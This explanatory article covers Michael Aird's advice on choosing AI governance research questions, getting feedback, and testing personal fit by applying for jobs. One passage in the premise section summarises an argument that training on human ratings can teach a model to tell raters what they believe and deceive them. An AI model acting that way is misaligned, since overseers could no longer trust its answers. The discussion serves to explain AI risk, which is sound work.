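# Michael Aird's advice on impact-driven research and testing fit for AI governance

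## Who Michael Aird is and what his advice rests on

Michael Aird is a researcher, research manager and grantmaker who works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the early 2020s he gave a lot of career advice, in online posts, private calls and two very long podcast interviews, to people who wanted to do useful research but did not know where to start. He covered which questions to study, how to get useful criticism, when to apply for jobs, and how to move into AI governance. AI governance is work on the policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use advanced AI, rather than technical research on making the systems themselves safe.

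Most of his audience came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He posted much of the advice on its main discussion site, the EA Forum, under the name MichaelA. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had since attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom".

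Aird uses some of the movement's terms throughout his advice. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In impact-driven research, researchers choose questions for the good that the answers could do, whatever place those questions have in an academic discipline. Personal fit is how well a person would do in a kind of work, compared with other work open to them. Career capital is the skills, knowledge, contacts and reputation that make someone's later work more effective, so a first job can be worth taking for its career capital even if the research done there changes nothing.

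### From teaching to grantmaking

Aird was a teacher and a stand-up comedian before he went into research, according to the notes to Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, the second of the two interviews. His academic background was in political and cognitive psychology. His early research posts were at Convergence Analysis, the Center on Long-Term Risk (a summer fellowship) and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at the University of Oxford that closed in 2024. He worked there on longtermist macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the very long-run future.

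By December 2020 he was an associate researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, according to a staff list it posted on the Forum that month. He studied nuclear risk there and rose to senior research manager. By 2023 he and Amanda El-Dakhakhni were leading its AI governance and strategy team of about eight people. Aird mentions in his Forum profile that he also worked as a guest fund manager at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which gave him a say in who got grants.

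He came to AI governance as a generalist. In the 2023 interview he said that he was not a technical expert on AI, and that one could dispute whether he was an expert on AI governance either, since the field is so large. He knew a little about a lot of it. His lack of specialist expertise hardly matters for his advice on how to run a research project or a job search, but it matters more when he ranks particular policies.

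After that interview, he co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and was one of its directors until November 2023, according to IAPS's *Michael Aird*. He then went to RAND, an American policy research organisation, where he became an associate director of its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird*, a short staff biography, he joined the centre's predecessor in its early months and helped it grow to more than 100 people.

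He now leads AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants on AI and nuclear weapons. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a Longview job advertisement with a closing date of 11 June 2026, names him as Program Director, and Longview listed him as AI Program Director on its team page in November 2026. He presumably started after 24 August 2025, the closing date for applications in an earlier advertisement for the post, *AI Programme Director*. He remains an adviser to IAPS and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and he sits on the board of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

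The new job is a different kind of work. Longview's grantmakers look for projects, question the people who propose them, estimate what a grant would achieve for its cost, and sometimes recruit someone to found a new organisation. In 2025, Longview directed over $50 million across its AI and nuclear programmes and supported more than 50 projects. Aird's advice predates all this, and doesn't include anything he may have learned at RAND and Longview about which research policymakers use or which careers worked out.

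### What AI governance researchers do

In the 2023 interview, Aird defined governance roughly as everything other than making a good system, that is, how people use AI and arrange society around it. Governments are only one part of that. The definition is so broad that his team's projects at the time are a better guide to what he meant.

One researcher, Ben Cottier, studied how advances in large language models spread, including how soon other developers match an advance, by what route, and what slows them down. The answers bear on how many companies or states will be working at the frontier at any one time, and so on how many a safety policy would have to reach. In another project, the team was compiling a database of concrete policies that might reduce AI risk and that the US government might carry out in the next five to ten years. Aird found it odd that nobody had done this already, and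 thought the field had been too small for anyone to get round to it. A third project was about the likely effects of recent US export controls on China. The team was also collecting steps that AI companies could plausibly agree to take fairly soon, in a form it could present to them.

The work on these projects was reading, interviewing, estimating and writing for a particular reader who might act on the result. Nobody was building or training a model. Much of the field still works this way, though some of the questions have become more specific. In 2025, for example, researchers at GovAI developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether an AI company is following its own safety rules.

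In the same interview, Aird said in passing that about 100 people, or perhaps 400, were working on the problem. Both figures fit a count for 2022, which found the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff in non-technical work (governance, policy, advocacy) and about 300 in technical safety research. A September 2025 update of that count found roughly 500 in non-technical work and 600 in technical research. By these counts, non-technical work grew fivefold in three years, while technical research doubled.

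The counts are rough. They cover organisations that specialise in AI safety, so they miss university researchers who work on it under another label. They also include people whose work is only loosely related. The 2025 list credits one Cambridge research centre with 25 staff, but a member of that centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Fifty of the 500 non-technical staff are at the European Union's AI Office. Some of the growth may come from listing more organisations, but a cruder indicator also rose. The number of researchers who give AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar went from 45 to over 300 between the two counts. The field in 2026 is much larger than the one Aird described, and his observation that obvious projects were not being done is the part of his account most likely to be out of date.

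### The sources and their standing

Most of the advice is in two interviews and two Forum posts. The first interview, episode 52 of the podcast Hear This Idea, came out on 31 August 2022 and lasts nearly four hours. Aird used it to collect the advice people most often wanted from him. Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea* lists its topics, including whether to stay in academia, how to look for jobs at impact-driven organisations, and "reasoning transparency", which means writing so that readers can see what the author believes, how confidently, and on what grounds. In the second interview, episode 64, Aird applies the general approach to AI. It came out on 7 June 2023 and lasts about three and a half hours.

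*Don't think, just apply! (usually)* is the more argumentative of the two posts. Aird drafted it quickly and then expanded it with his co-author, Akash, and it mostly reflects Aird's thinking. They warn that parts of that thinking might be off. They also say that the yearly numbers of applications they suggest "feel pretty made up", though they stand by the general procedure. It would be a mistake to quote the numbers without that warning.

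The other post, from 2022, is an annotated list of recommended resources. In it, Aird estimates that he had given career advice to more than 200 people in the EA community since 2020. He adapted parts of the list from material that Rethink Priorities had prepared for applicants it turned down. The list largely replaces *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum*, an older and longer collection that he wrote after calls with more than 30 people, usually during EA conferences. He now considers the 2022 list a better place to start.

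Aird noticed patterns across two hundred conversations. Many people who wanted his career advice, for instance, had never worked through the free planning process offered by 80,000 Hours, the best-known careers organisation in effective altruism, and he usually told them to do so. By sitting on hiring committees and assessing grant applications, he learned things that an applicant cannot easily find out, such as how little time an employer spends on each candidate in the early rounds and how often a stated requirement is negotiable. He had also done a wide job search of his own in 2019. This experience makes him a good source on how small research organisations in effective altruism choose people.

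He is less well placed to know what happens afterwards. An adviser hears from the people who come back, and rarely from those who took the advice, got nowhere and went into something else. Someone on a hiring committee sees who did well in the selection process, but learns about the work of rejected applicants only by chance. Aird's advice rests on practical experience and judgement, and he does not claim to have run a study. In these posts he does not follow up his 200 advisees or compare them with similar people who got different advice.

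The people he met were also an unusual group. Most had already found effective altruism, and many had travelled to one of its conferences. They tended to know what existential risk was and to want a job at one of a few dozen organisations. His experience can't show how far the advice applies to a 45-year-old civil servant, or to an academic lawyer who finds the movement off-putting. Aird partly concedes this when he says the 2022 list will be most useful to people early in their careers who are interested in research, the long-term future and jobs at EA organisations.

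A milder worry is that Aird may have had a stake in his advice. He was an employer when he urged people to apply for more things, and employers gain from a larger pool of applicants. The 2023 interview also opens with the host advertising a vacancy at Rethink Priorities. This is a reason to check whether the advice covers the downsides for applicants as fully as the benefits to the organisation, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

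### The premise behind the advice

Aird's practical advice rests on a ranking of the world's problems that puts reducing existential risk at or near the top. He first became interested in doing good through malaria and extreme poverty, and came to this view gradually. He does not think everyone should work on AI. In the 2023 interview he placed it among the top five or so issues and said that work on catastrophic biological risks might be about as valuable.

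In that interview he made the case for AI in a few short claims, which he told listeners he would not properly justify. He said that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution is very likely possible, and that several skilled and well-funded groups are trying to build it. He said one of them will probably succeed eventually, quite possibly within decades, and that an existential catastrophe is then plausible because the easiest way to build such a system is unsafe.

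For the last claim he relied on an argument by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written about how AI systems might come to take control from people. Suppose a company trains a very large model on people's ratings of its answers. Because the raters are sometimes wrong, a model that is good enough at predicting their ratings will score best by giving the answer the rater believes, even when it has the correct one available. The training then rewards deception, though nobody intended it and the model needs no malice or consciousness. Aird's example was a model that learns that "omelettes" earns a reward and "bacon" does not, and then spends some of its effort working out what the rater thinks.

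One of the hosts, Luca, objected that the head of an AI company would die in the catastrophe too, so self-interest should make the company careful. Aird answered with a toy example. If a company moves fast, it makes a lot of money and the risk of catastrophe goes up by one percentage point; if it waits, the risk goes down by one point. A person who cares mainly about their own life and profits may accept the extra risk because nearly all of the expected loss falls on other people. Drivers similarly accept a small chance of dying on the road. Company leaders can also tell themselves that a rival will go ahead anyway. If this is right, good intentions inside the companies will not be enough and somebody has to work on rules and coordination, which is the argument for working on governance in particular. The percentages are invented, though, so the example shows only that such a trade-off is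 possible, not how often real companies face one.

Aird wanted to show only that AI risk is a plausible thing to build a career on. He compared it to wearing a seatbelt, which people do against a fairly small chance of a crash. He thought it would be crazy to be more than 99% sure that things would go well if nobody made it their goal. Readers could accept all of this without agreeing that existential risk should come first, because that also depends on how much good the same person could do elsewhere and on whether one more researcher would lower the risk at all. Aird pointed to further reading, granted that people could make counterarguments to everything he had said, and left those to a later episode.

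This gap matters more for some of Aird's advice than for the rest. A reader who still puts malaria first, as Aird did at first, can use nearly everything he says about picking a question, getting feedback and testing fit by applying for real jobs. But for that reader, the choice of AI governance as a field loses its support.

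## Choosing useful research questions and getting feedback

Someone who has decided to work on AI risk still has to choose among far more questions than they have time to research. In a 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Aird suggested working backward from the desired outcome in three layers. The top layer is a set of theories of victory, which are broad accounts of how the world could come through the development of advanced AI safely. The middle layer is intermediate goals, which are changes that would support one or more of those theories, such as better monitoring of large computing clusters. The bottom layer is concrete actions, such as asking a particular chip company to add a specific feature.

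The researcher decides how much weight each theory deserves, then judges how much each goal would help or harm each theory. The last step is to judge how much each action would advance each goal. Aird pictured a diagram with green arrows for help and red arrows for harm, with thicker arrows for larger effects.

### Theories of victory

Aird described five theories:

- Countries set up treaties and institutions that monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects. His model was the system that limits nuclear weapons, which includes the International Atomic Energy Agency.
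- The United States and some allies use their own power to prevent unsafe development, for instance by controlling exports of AI chips and keeping some research secret.
- The leading AI companies come to take safety seriously and coordinate among themselves. Their best practices turn into industry standards and later into law.
- One company builds a system that is safe and just capable enough to help end the period of greatest danger, perhaps by doing safety research or helping to set up a treaty.
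- The world muddles through without a single plan, because many imperfect safeguards overlap and institutions adapt from year to year.

All five also need a lot of technical research on getting AI systems to do what their operators intend.

A theory's weight is the share of effort it deserves, which can differ from its chance of coming true. For example, if the companies would coordinate anyway, extra work on coordination adds little. Aird gave sample weights of 20% to the US-led theory, 15% to the international one and 10% to the company-led one.

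Two of the goals he discussed show how the weights are meant to work. Technical ways of tracking AI chips would help both a US-led and an international regime, since either would need to know where the chips are. The export controls that the US imposed on China in October 2022 probably help a US-led regime by keeping more of the world's chips in the US and allied countries, but they probably hurt an international one by raising tension with China.

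A goal's score is the sum of its effects on each theory, with each effect multiplied by that theory's weight. Aird gave no effect scores, so the ones in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Goal | Effect on US-led regime (weight 0.20) | Effect on international regime (weight 0.15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip monitoring | +2 | +2 | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Export controls | +2 | −2 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
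| Export controls, if they push China to join a regime | +2 | +1 | 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 |
| Chip monitoring, if it is easy to evade | +1 | +1 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |

Chip monitoring easily beats export controls on the first two rows. But Aird mentioned that export controls might give the US leverage to bring China into an agreement. If that is right, and monitoring is also easy to evade, the order reverses. Swapping the two weights changes the value for export controls from 0.10 to −0.10, or from mildly good to mildly harmful. The table also leaves out 65% of the total weight.

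Aird did not expect anyone to fill in all the numbers, and warned that they "won't be super robust". The exercise is more useful for finding which goals several theories require and which guess changes the answer. In this example, a lot depends on how China responds to export controls, which a researcher could study.

The ranking also depends on urgency. Aird thought a treaty was less likely to succeed than coordination among companies, but states take years to negotiate treaties, while companies can change their practices quickly. He therefore wanted some people to start working on treaties immediately, accepting that they might have to give up four years later.

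Aird also liked the reverse of this method, called threat modelling. The researcher writes a story in which things go badly, draws it as a flow chart, and looks for steps that somebody could block. In one of Aird's examples, companies rush for profit without understanding that their systems might deceive them. In another, careful companies keep racing because careless ones are close behind. He also imagined governments taking over development and treating it as a military race, and dangerous methods spreading until an ordinary university laboratory could use them. He made up these examples during the interview and said he had mostly worked with theories of victory. He wanted researchers to spend at least some time on each approach, since both are simplifications and may miss different things.

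### The 2022 survey

In October and November 2022, Aird helped run Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023. It defines an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Its example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. The team invited 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about the field to answer questions about 53 goals, and 107 (47%) responded.

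Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had commissioned the survey. As Aird recalled the wording, the question was how excited or worried respondents would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on the goal for at least five years. They answered on a scale from −3 to 3. This was a narrower question than whether the goal was good. Aird pointed out that respondents were probably imagining a careful funder, and might have been much more worried about other people pursuing the same goal. A goal may also benefit from more money but have little use for another researcher.

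In the interview he listed these goals among the most popular:

- better security and monitoring of very large computing clusters around the world
- more people at the top AI companies in democracies believing that advanced AI poses massive risks
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination among the leading companies
- a lower chance of conflict between great powers

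Respondents also favored publishing AI research more cautiously, holding companies legally liable when their products do harm, and spending government money on AI safety research. They mostly disliked more government spending on general AI research and development.

Aird put the standard deviation of the excitement scores at 1.3, though he wasn't sure he had done the statistics right. He took this as a fair amount of consensus, since it is roughly the distance between "a little excited" and "moderately excited". That seems a little generous, because if a goal averaged +1.5 and the answers followed a bell curve, about one respondent in eight would still give it a negative, or worried, score. The average would also have a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so neighbouring goals in the ranking may be tied. Aird similarly guessed that many respondents would rank the top goal twelfth, or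 the twelfth goal first.

In a separate question, respondents rated the "robustness" of their answers, meaning how likely a fair amount of further research or debate was to change them. The average rating was around the middle of the scale. It was sensible to measure this separately from agreement, because how much a field agrees on a goal doesn't show how confident its members are.

The survey can't fill in Aird's diagram because respondents did not rate each goal on the assumption that a particular theory of victory was right. A high score might mean that a goal helps under every theory, or that it helps a great deal under one popular theory. A survey may also be the wrong way to find good goals, because it collects what people already believe, and people who talk to each other constantly can share a mistake. To find a goal that everyone has missed, somebody has to reason back from the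 catastrophe, look for obstacles, and check which laws and technologies are available.

The survey also asked open questions, and respondents suggested third-party organisations that audit AI companies, ways to slow progress in AI capabilities, and exercises for thinking through future scenarios. Still, the survey is better evidence of where the field agreed than of what would work. Aird valued it partly for showing that agreement. He thought the field had become too ready to say that nobody could know what to do, and that agreement on some goals gave people a mandate to pursue them.

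Agreement was stronger when researchers asked about specific company practices. In a 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, found "overwhelming support" for many of them, including risk assessments before release and third-party audits of models. Respondents could endorse every practice without giving anything up, whereas a funder has to choose between goals. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a later review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, describes a related trade-off, in which recommendations that are easy to agree with tend to be weak and strong ones make sense only to readers who share certain unusual beliefs. Ranking recommendations by average score therefore probably favours those that are easy to agree with.

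### Whether the ranking still holds

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is now four years old and came out just before ChatGPT. One of its authors wrote in a comment under the survey that later events had "majorly changed the landscape" and that readers might notice odd omissions. The author still thought it was a good second-stage introduction to the field, and raised the possibility of a follow-up in a year or two.

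The survey respondents' enthusiasm for chips might also have been due to timing, since most responded just after the US export controls. When one of the podcast's hosts raised this, Aird replied that senior people at a closed conference in September 2022, a month before the controls, were already keen on chip policy. That is decent evidence that news of the controls didn't cause the enthusiasm, though many of the same people may have attended the conference and answered the survey.

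More recent work covers only parts of the list. GovAI's 2025 work on compliance reviews shows that auditing, which some respondents suggested, is still an active research topic. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European policymakers, researchers and NGOs about the future of AI governance in a two-round Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and then answer again. They looked for the main tensions in European AI governance and did not re-rate the 53 goals. A researcher in 2026 can use the old list as a set of candidates, but should check each one against current law and technology before relying on its rank.

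### Turning goals into research questions

Aird used the results to identify three kinds of useful research. One is research on how to achieve goals that people like and feel fairly sure about. For chip monitoring, that means finding out which companies and agencies would have to act and exactly what to ask of them. He also warned that one more researcher may not make much difference to great-power conflict, because nearly everyone wants less of it and many people already work on it.

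Where people disagree about a goal, the question is whether to pursue it at all. Aird suggested interviewing people on each side, or arranging debates between them, to find the cruxes, the beliefs that would change someone's mind if they turned out to be false. If respondents are all unsure, the researcher instead has to find out what makes the goal hard to judge. Aird thought vague descriptions in the survey caused some of the low robustness, so defining the options more clearly would also be a contribution.

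Other uncertainties affect many goals at once. One of his examples was how competently a government would act if it took AI risk seriously. Progress on that question would help settle the value of briefing officials, of a US-led regime, and of leaving more to the companies.

This still leaves a long list. Once a researcher has ruled out the weak options, Aird would have them choose mostly by personal fit.

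### Judgement and speed

Aird said that broad strategic questions, such as what a given theory of victory requires, take good judgement. By this he meant the ability to break a messy question into parts, notice the considerations that matter and drop the rest, and divide time accordingly. One part may deserve three weeks and another two days. The common failure is to spend two years on a single part.

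Suppose a funder wants to know whether to back research on chip tracking. The answer depends on whether tracking can work, whether chip makers would adopt it, and whether any government would use the data. A researcher with a technical background might spend months on the engineering because it is the most comfortable part. If a few calls with officials then suggest that no government would act on the data, most of that time will have been wasted.

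People can practise this by finding a project proposal that an experienced researcher has commented on, hiding the comments, writing down whether the project should go ahead and why, and then comparing their answer with the comments. Deciding as if they had to approve the funding is harder than leaving a few remarks, and probably better training.

The skills needed for narrower projects are more ordinary. For a study of how to set up a particular kind of treaty, Aird wanted someone who knew the subject, could review the literature, and could find the right experts and learn from them.

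He also distinguished between slow academic research and fast research meant to inform a decision. He said people in government often see academics as too abstract and much too slow. An official who has to settle next year's plan needs to answer a question that spans disciplines, using mixed and imperfect evidence. That answer will be worse than an academic's answer to a tidier question, but the official's question may matter more. Aird wanted both kinds of work. Elsewhere in the interview, he raised a drawback of fast research. Policies tend to stick once they are in place, so a hurried answer can lock in a worse policy than another year of thought would have produced.

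### Reasoning transparency

A large part of the case for reasoning transparency is that a decision-maker who gets a fast, imperfect answer needs to know how far to trust it. A writer can put the conclusion first, say which considerations matter most, give a rough probability, and disclose whether a claim comes from a careful search or a quick look at two articles.

In the interview, Aird put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 25%, but added that he had not thought about the number much and had mostly deferred to other people. Listeners who hear this caveat know not to count his figure as independent evidence alongside the estimates he relied on.

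He thought the practice sounds obvious but is very rare among people who aren't consciously attempting it. Effective Thesis' *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide for students and researchers, partly blames academic incentives, which don't always reward this kind of openness. It also argues that the habit helps writers, because laying out the steps exposes problems they would miss if they were only trying to satisfy a journal. Transparent reasoning can still be wrong, but its errors are easier for others to find, which is only useful if someone reads the work in time.

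### Getting feedback

Aird's advice on feedback is mostly to ask for it sooner. In his November 2021 post *Some readings & notes on how to do high-quality, efficient research*, he suggests showing people a project plan or outline before putting in much work. The general shape of a full draft is already fairly fixed, and reviewers who see only that draft tend to correct details, even if the real problem is the research question.

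Aird thought the most useful reviewers know the author and the project, know more than the author about the topic, or have good judgement in general. He also recommended asking people who are somewhat sceptical or negative. He thought researchers talk to experts too little and too late, and said notes from those conversations can be worth sharing even if the project fails. At Rethink Priorities, any project expected to take more than three weeks of full-time work needed a written plan and a review at the end. He suggested returning to the plan about halfway through to check whether the work had drifted from it.

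Aird had done about six months of academic research and worked for 15 months at effective altruism organisations when he wrote this list of advice. He wrote it after managing his first junior researchers, whose projects had gone less well than they could have because he had not thought to pass on things he already knew. The advice is therefore based on only a few failures, which he had seen himself.

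Giving early feedback takes time and effort. *Asking for advice*, a post that Aird recommends, describes giving input as anything from "costly and annoying to incredibly rewarding", depending partly on whether the reviewer feels that the author values their time. Specific questions such as "Is the second argument wrong?" help because they are quicker to answer than "any thoughts?"

A more commercial version of the advice treats research as a product and readers as customers. It assumes that most of a beginner's ideas are bad and that nobody will read the results by default. A new researcher should therefore write down at least ten ideas, ask someone senior to pick the best few, see which ones excite people, and drop the rest. Aird's approach includes the same early tests, but he judges a question by whether its answer would change what someone should do. This is a different standard because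 readers can be excited by work that wouldn't change what anyone should do.

Critics of the product view add that it rewards pleasing senior people, who may be wrong about what matters. This is a bigger danger in a young field, where no one has a long record of being right. Defenders can reply that beginners' ideas usually fail because beginners don't know what others have already tried, which a senior reader can spot in minutes. The reply is convincing for a researcher's first year or two, and is a reason to give a reviewer's facts more weight than their enthusiasm.

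Publishing needs a different sort of feedback, because even true and well-argued work can do harm. Aird worried about research that draws reckless people to a dangerous technology or ties AI risk to one political party. He liked research partly because the author can finish the work before deciding whom to show it to and how to frame it.

At that point he recommended consulting other people who could have published the same thing. Suppose ten well-meaning researchers each come across a harmful idea, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The 10% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of people deciding alone. Aird therefore advised talking to others first, including some who are habitually worried, such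 as people who stayed out of policy work for fear of doing damage. He did not want this to become an excuse for endless delay, so for an action that the field already thinks is probably good, he suggested talking to three people about the specific plan and then going ahead.

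## Applying for real positions as a test of fit

Personal fit is hard to judge just by thinking about it, so Aird usually advises testing it by applying for many real jobs, grants, internships and degree programmes. In *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* (April 2022), Aird and his co-author Akash rank this above reading about a field, taking short courses or doing independent projects. They recommend those only if there is time left over.

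### The argument for applying

A first application form often takes only 30 to 120 minutes, and people can easily spend that long deciding whether to apply, by reading about the organisation, going to a Q&A, talking to someone who works there and trying to estimate their chances. Aird thinks most of this effort is wasted, because offers are very hard to predict and applying gives a real answer for about the same effort.

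Applying also doesn't commit anyone to taking the job. At each stage, the applicant only has to decide whether the next stage is worth the time. Employers turn down most applicants, so someone who agonises over moving to Washington before applying will probably never have to make that decision. Aird would leave it until there is an offer, or at least a long work test, which is a sample task used to assess applicants.

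People can gain from applying even when they get no offer. A work test shows them what the job involves, whether they enjoy it and roughly how good they are at it, and it gives them some practice. Employers sometimes recommend rejected applicants to other organisations or come back to them later.

Michael and Akash therefore suggest about 20 applications a year for people who are looking for work and about 5 for people who plan to stay where they are. The numbers are admittedly made up, based mainly on what Michael did himself. They think 50 is probably too many. For each opening, the applicant quickly guesses whether it would be among the year's best 20 (or 5), considering how much they would want it, how good it would be, their chances and the time involved. If the guess is "probably", they apply and stop thinking about it.

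Some things still deserve thought beforehand, such as which kinds of role to aim for and which skills to develop. It can also be worth working out what some employers look for but don't advertise, though Aird thought this was rarely necessary at effective altruism organisations. He also warned people not to rule themselves out over a missing qualification or a start date two months too early, since employers may be flexible about both.

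A commenter who had led or helped with many hiring rounds over a decade agreed with most of this. People who reached the final stage often told the commenter that they had applied only because a friend pushed them to. The commenter also regularly searched Open Philanthropy's records of past applicants to fill jobs elsewhere. One person whom Open Philanthropy had rejected got a think tank job this way, and soon afterwards a very influential role in the White House. This is good evidence that a failed application can help the applicant later, but the commenter didn't say how many people in those records never heard from anyone again.

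### Aird's own search

In 2019, Aird applied for about 20 roles of very different kinds and levels. He got two offers, both for jobs he hadn't expected to suit him and wouldn't have applied for if he had screened himself out. One organisation changed the role to fit him. On reflection he was happy to accept either, and the job he took eventually led to work closer to what he had originally wanted.

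The other offer followed a rejection. Around July, he reached the end of one selection process but didn't get the role, partly because he was reluctant to leave his job before the end of the year. A related organisation, which had some of the same people on its hiring committee, then invited him to apply for a similar job with a later start. Some organisations that had quickly rejected him later asked him to apply for more senior roles.

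One case shows that a sensible person can badly misjudge which jobs they will be offered, but not how often this happens. People whose 20 applications led to no offers are also less likely to write a post recommending the method.

Twenty applications might be a reasonable number. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance of an offer and that the results are independent. The chance of at least one offer is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

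In practice, an applicant's results are correlated because employers look for similar things. Suppose half of applicants have a 9% chance at every employer and half have a 1% chance, and nobody knows which group they are in. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one offer falls to about 52%. For people in the weaker group, the chance is only 18%, and sending more of the same applications won't help them much. They would do better to try different kinds of role, as Aird did.

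### What rejections and work tests reveal

Aird says that a single rejection is weak evidence about fit, but that many rejections for one type of role are decent evidence of poor fit. In another invented example, good fits pass the first stage 30% of the time and poor fits 10%, and an applicant starts out 50% confident of being a good fit. After one rejection, the probability of being a good fit is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 44%. After ten independent rejections, it is about 7%. Passing on the first application would instead raise it from 50% to 75%.

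The ten rejections are good evidence of poor fit only if they are independent. If all ten employers were put off by the same badly laid-out CV, the rejections are evidence of a problem with the CV. Aird applied a similar rule to a commenter who had applied for about nine roles at one company and had six rejections so far. He thought more than five rejections from one organisation was reason enough to try many others as well.

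The stage at which an applicant is rejected also matters. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a written application, followed for selected applicants by an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes, and then a paid work test, an interview and reference checks. Unlike failing the reasoning test, failing the work test might be evidence that someone can't write a good policy memo.

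Vaidehi's *When in doubt, apply*, a companion piece that Aird mostly agrees with, gives the example of a grantmaker that asks applicants to evaluate a sample grant. The piece recommends staying close to the time limit, partly because needing far longer can be a sign that the work doesn't suit the person, though some people are just bad at timed tests.

Employers rarely help applicants interpret a rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examines rejection letters from 20 organisations, including GovAI. Many organisations send the same letter to people who nearly got in and people who had no chance, and almost all of them say to reapply. A few do better, such as Lateral Workshop, which tells its top rejected applicants that they were close. Even a percentile rank would be useful mainly at the extremes, as *Rethinking application feedback* points out, because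 someone in the middle still wouldn't know what had gone wrong. Some rejections have no lesson in them. An employer commenting on *Thank you for your time* described having to pick one of three finalists who could all do the job.

### Costs to other people

One objection in the comments was that people who apply without thinking will flood employers with applications. Aird thought this was only slightly true, since a clearly bad application takes very little time to reject and a two-hour work test takes about ten minutes to mark. He guessed that employers would welcome applications from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting. Vaidehi's threshold for the chance of accepting is higher, at 25%.

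The commenter replied that the main problem with a bigger pile is that it leaves less time for strong applications, and any quick filter will reject some of them. The minutes spent on weak applications matter less. This seems right, and the problem has grown. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews with career changers and people on the hiring side, mentions one organisation that received 670 applications for a single post. Reading them would take 56 hours at five minutes each, or under six hours at the 30 seconds per CV that one interviewee reported, which is too little time to judge a career. Some employers also don't want marginal applicants. A commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* would be tempted to tell people who doubted their fit not to apply.

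Applicants also lose time collectively. A commenter on Nick (2026), *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be about as good. That is too strong, because if ability follows a bell curve, the best of 670 people is on average about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than the best of 67. But an employer would get that whole gain only from a test that predicted performance perfectly. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with performance, the gain is about half as large, and applicants together still spend ten times as many hours.

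A commenter with about 12 years of charity work, and enough money to continue without a job in the movement, worried instead about taking a place from someone who needed it more. That person might run out of money and leave, or join a company that makes AI more capable. Selection is also unreliable, so the commenter might be worse at the job than the person they displaced.

Aird answered that the first-choice candidate is often much better than the second, and that the runner-up can usually find something else, sometimes with the employer's help. Some organisations hire nobody if no applicant is good enough, or hire an extra person if two are. He accepted that selection is noisy but thought that several work tests, a structured interview and references are better than guesswork.

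The commenter had hired for two roles. In one, the ranking was clear, and in the other, two or three people were about equal. Near-ties are probably more common now that more people apply. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. So the objection is stronger than in 2022, but it is mainly a reason to think before accepting an offer. Vaidehi suggests asking the employer at that point what it would do if the applicant declined. The objection no longer applies if the employer would hire nobody.

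### Strain and burnout

Another commenter disliked disappointing people, and so might stay in a selection process for too long. Aird replied that employers don't mind withdrawals, since a 75% chance of withdrawing only divides an application's expected value by four, and early stages take little effort to assess. The commenter already believed this and still felt averse to withdrawing. For someone like that, that discomfort is a real downside to weigh when deciding whether to apply.

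Rejection can wear people down too. Dee Kathuria, a recruiting consultant at Open Philanthropy who took part in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, had broadly followed Aird's advice during a mid-career job search and burned out halfway through. Kathuria then volunteered at several organisations and chose roles more carefully. Finding a job took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. Late-stage rejections helped most because they gave the most information.

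Aird replied that he had told people not to think for too long about applications that are quick to make, not merely to "just apply". He expected that some readers had taken the advice too far, perhaps after reading only the title, but thought the post had been a useful nudge overall. That may be true, but Kathuria's applications took up to five hours each, including research, interviews and tests. Someone who sets aside 20 hours for 20 applications could end up needing 100.

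### Competition in 2025 and 2026

Competition has become much tougher since Aird's search. GovAI received 9,700 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report lists 81 fellows for 2025, though the director's note gives 74; with either figure, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

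But acceptance rates may have stopped falling. GovAI more than doubled its fellowship places in 2025, so places grew slightly faster than applications. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1–5%. Its staff guess that rates across AI safety programmes have been roughly constant for two years, because the programmes have expanded.

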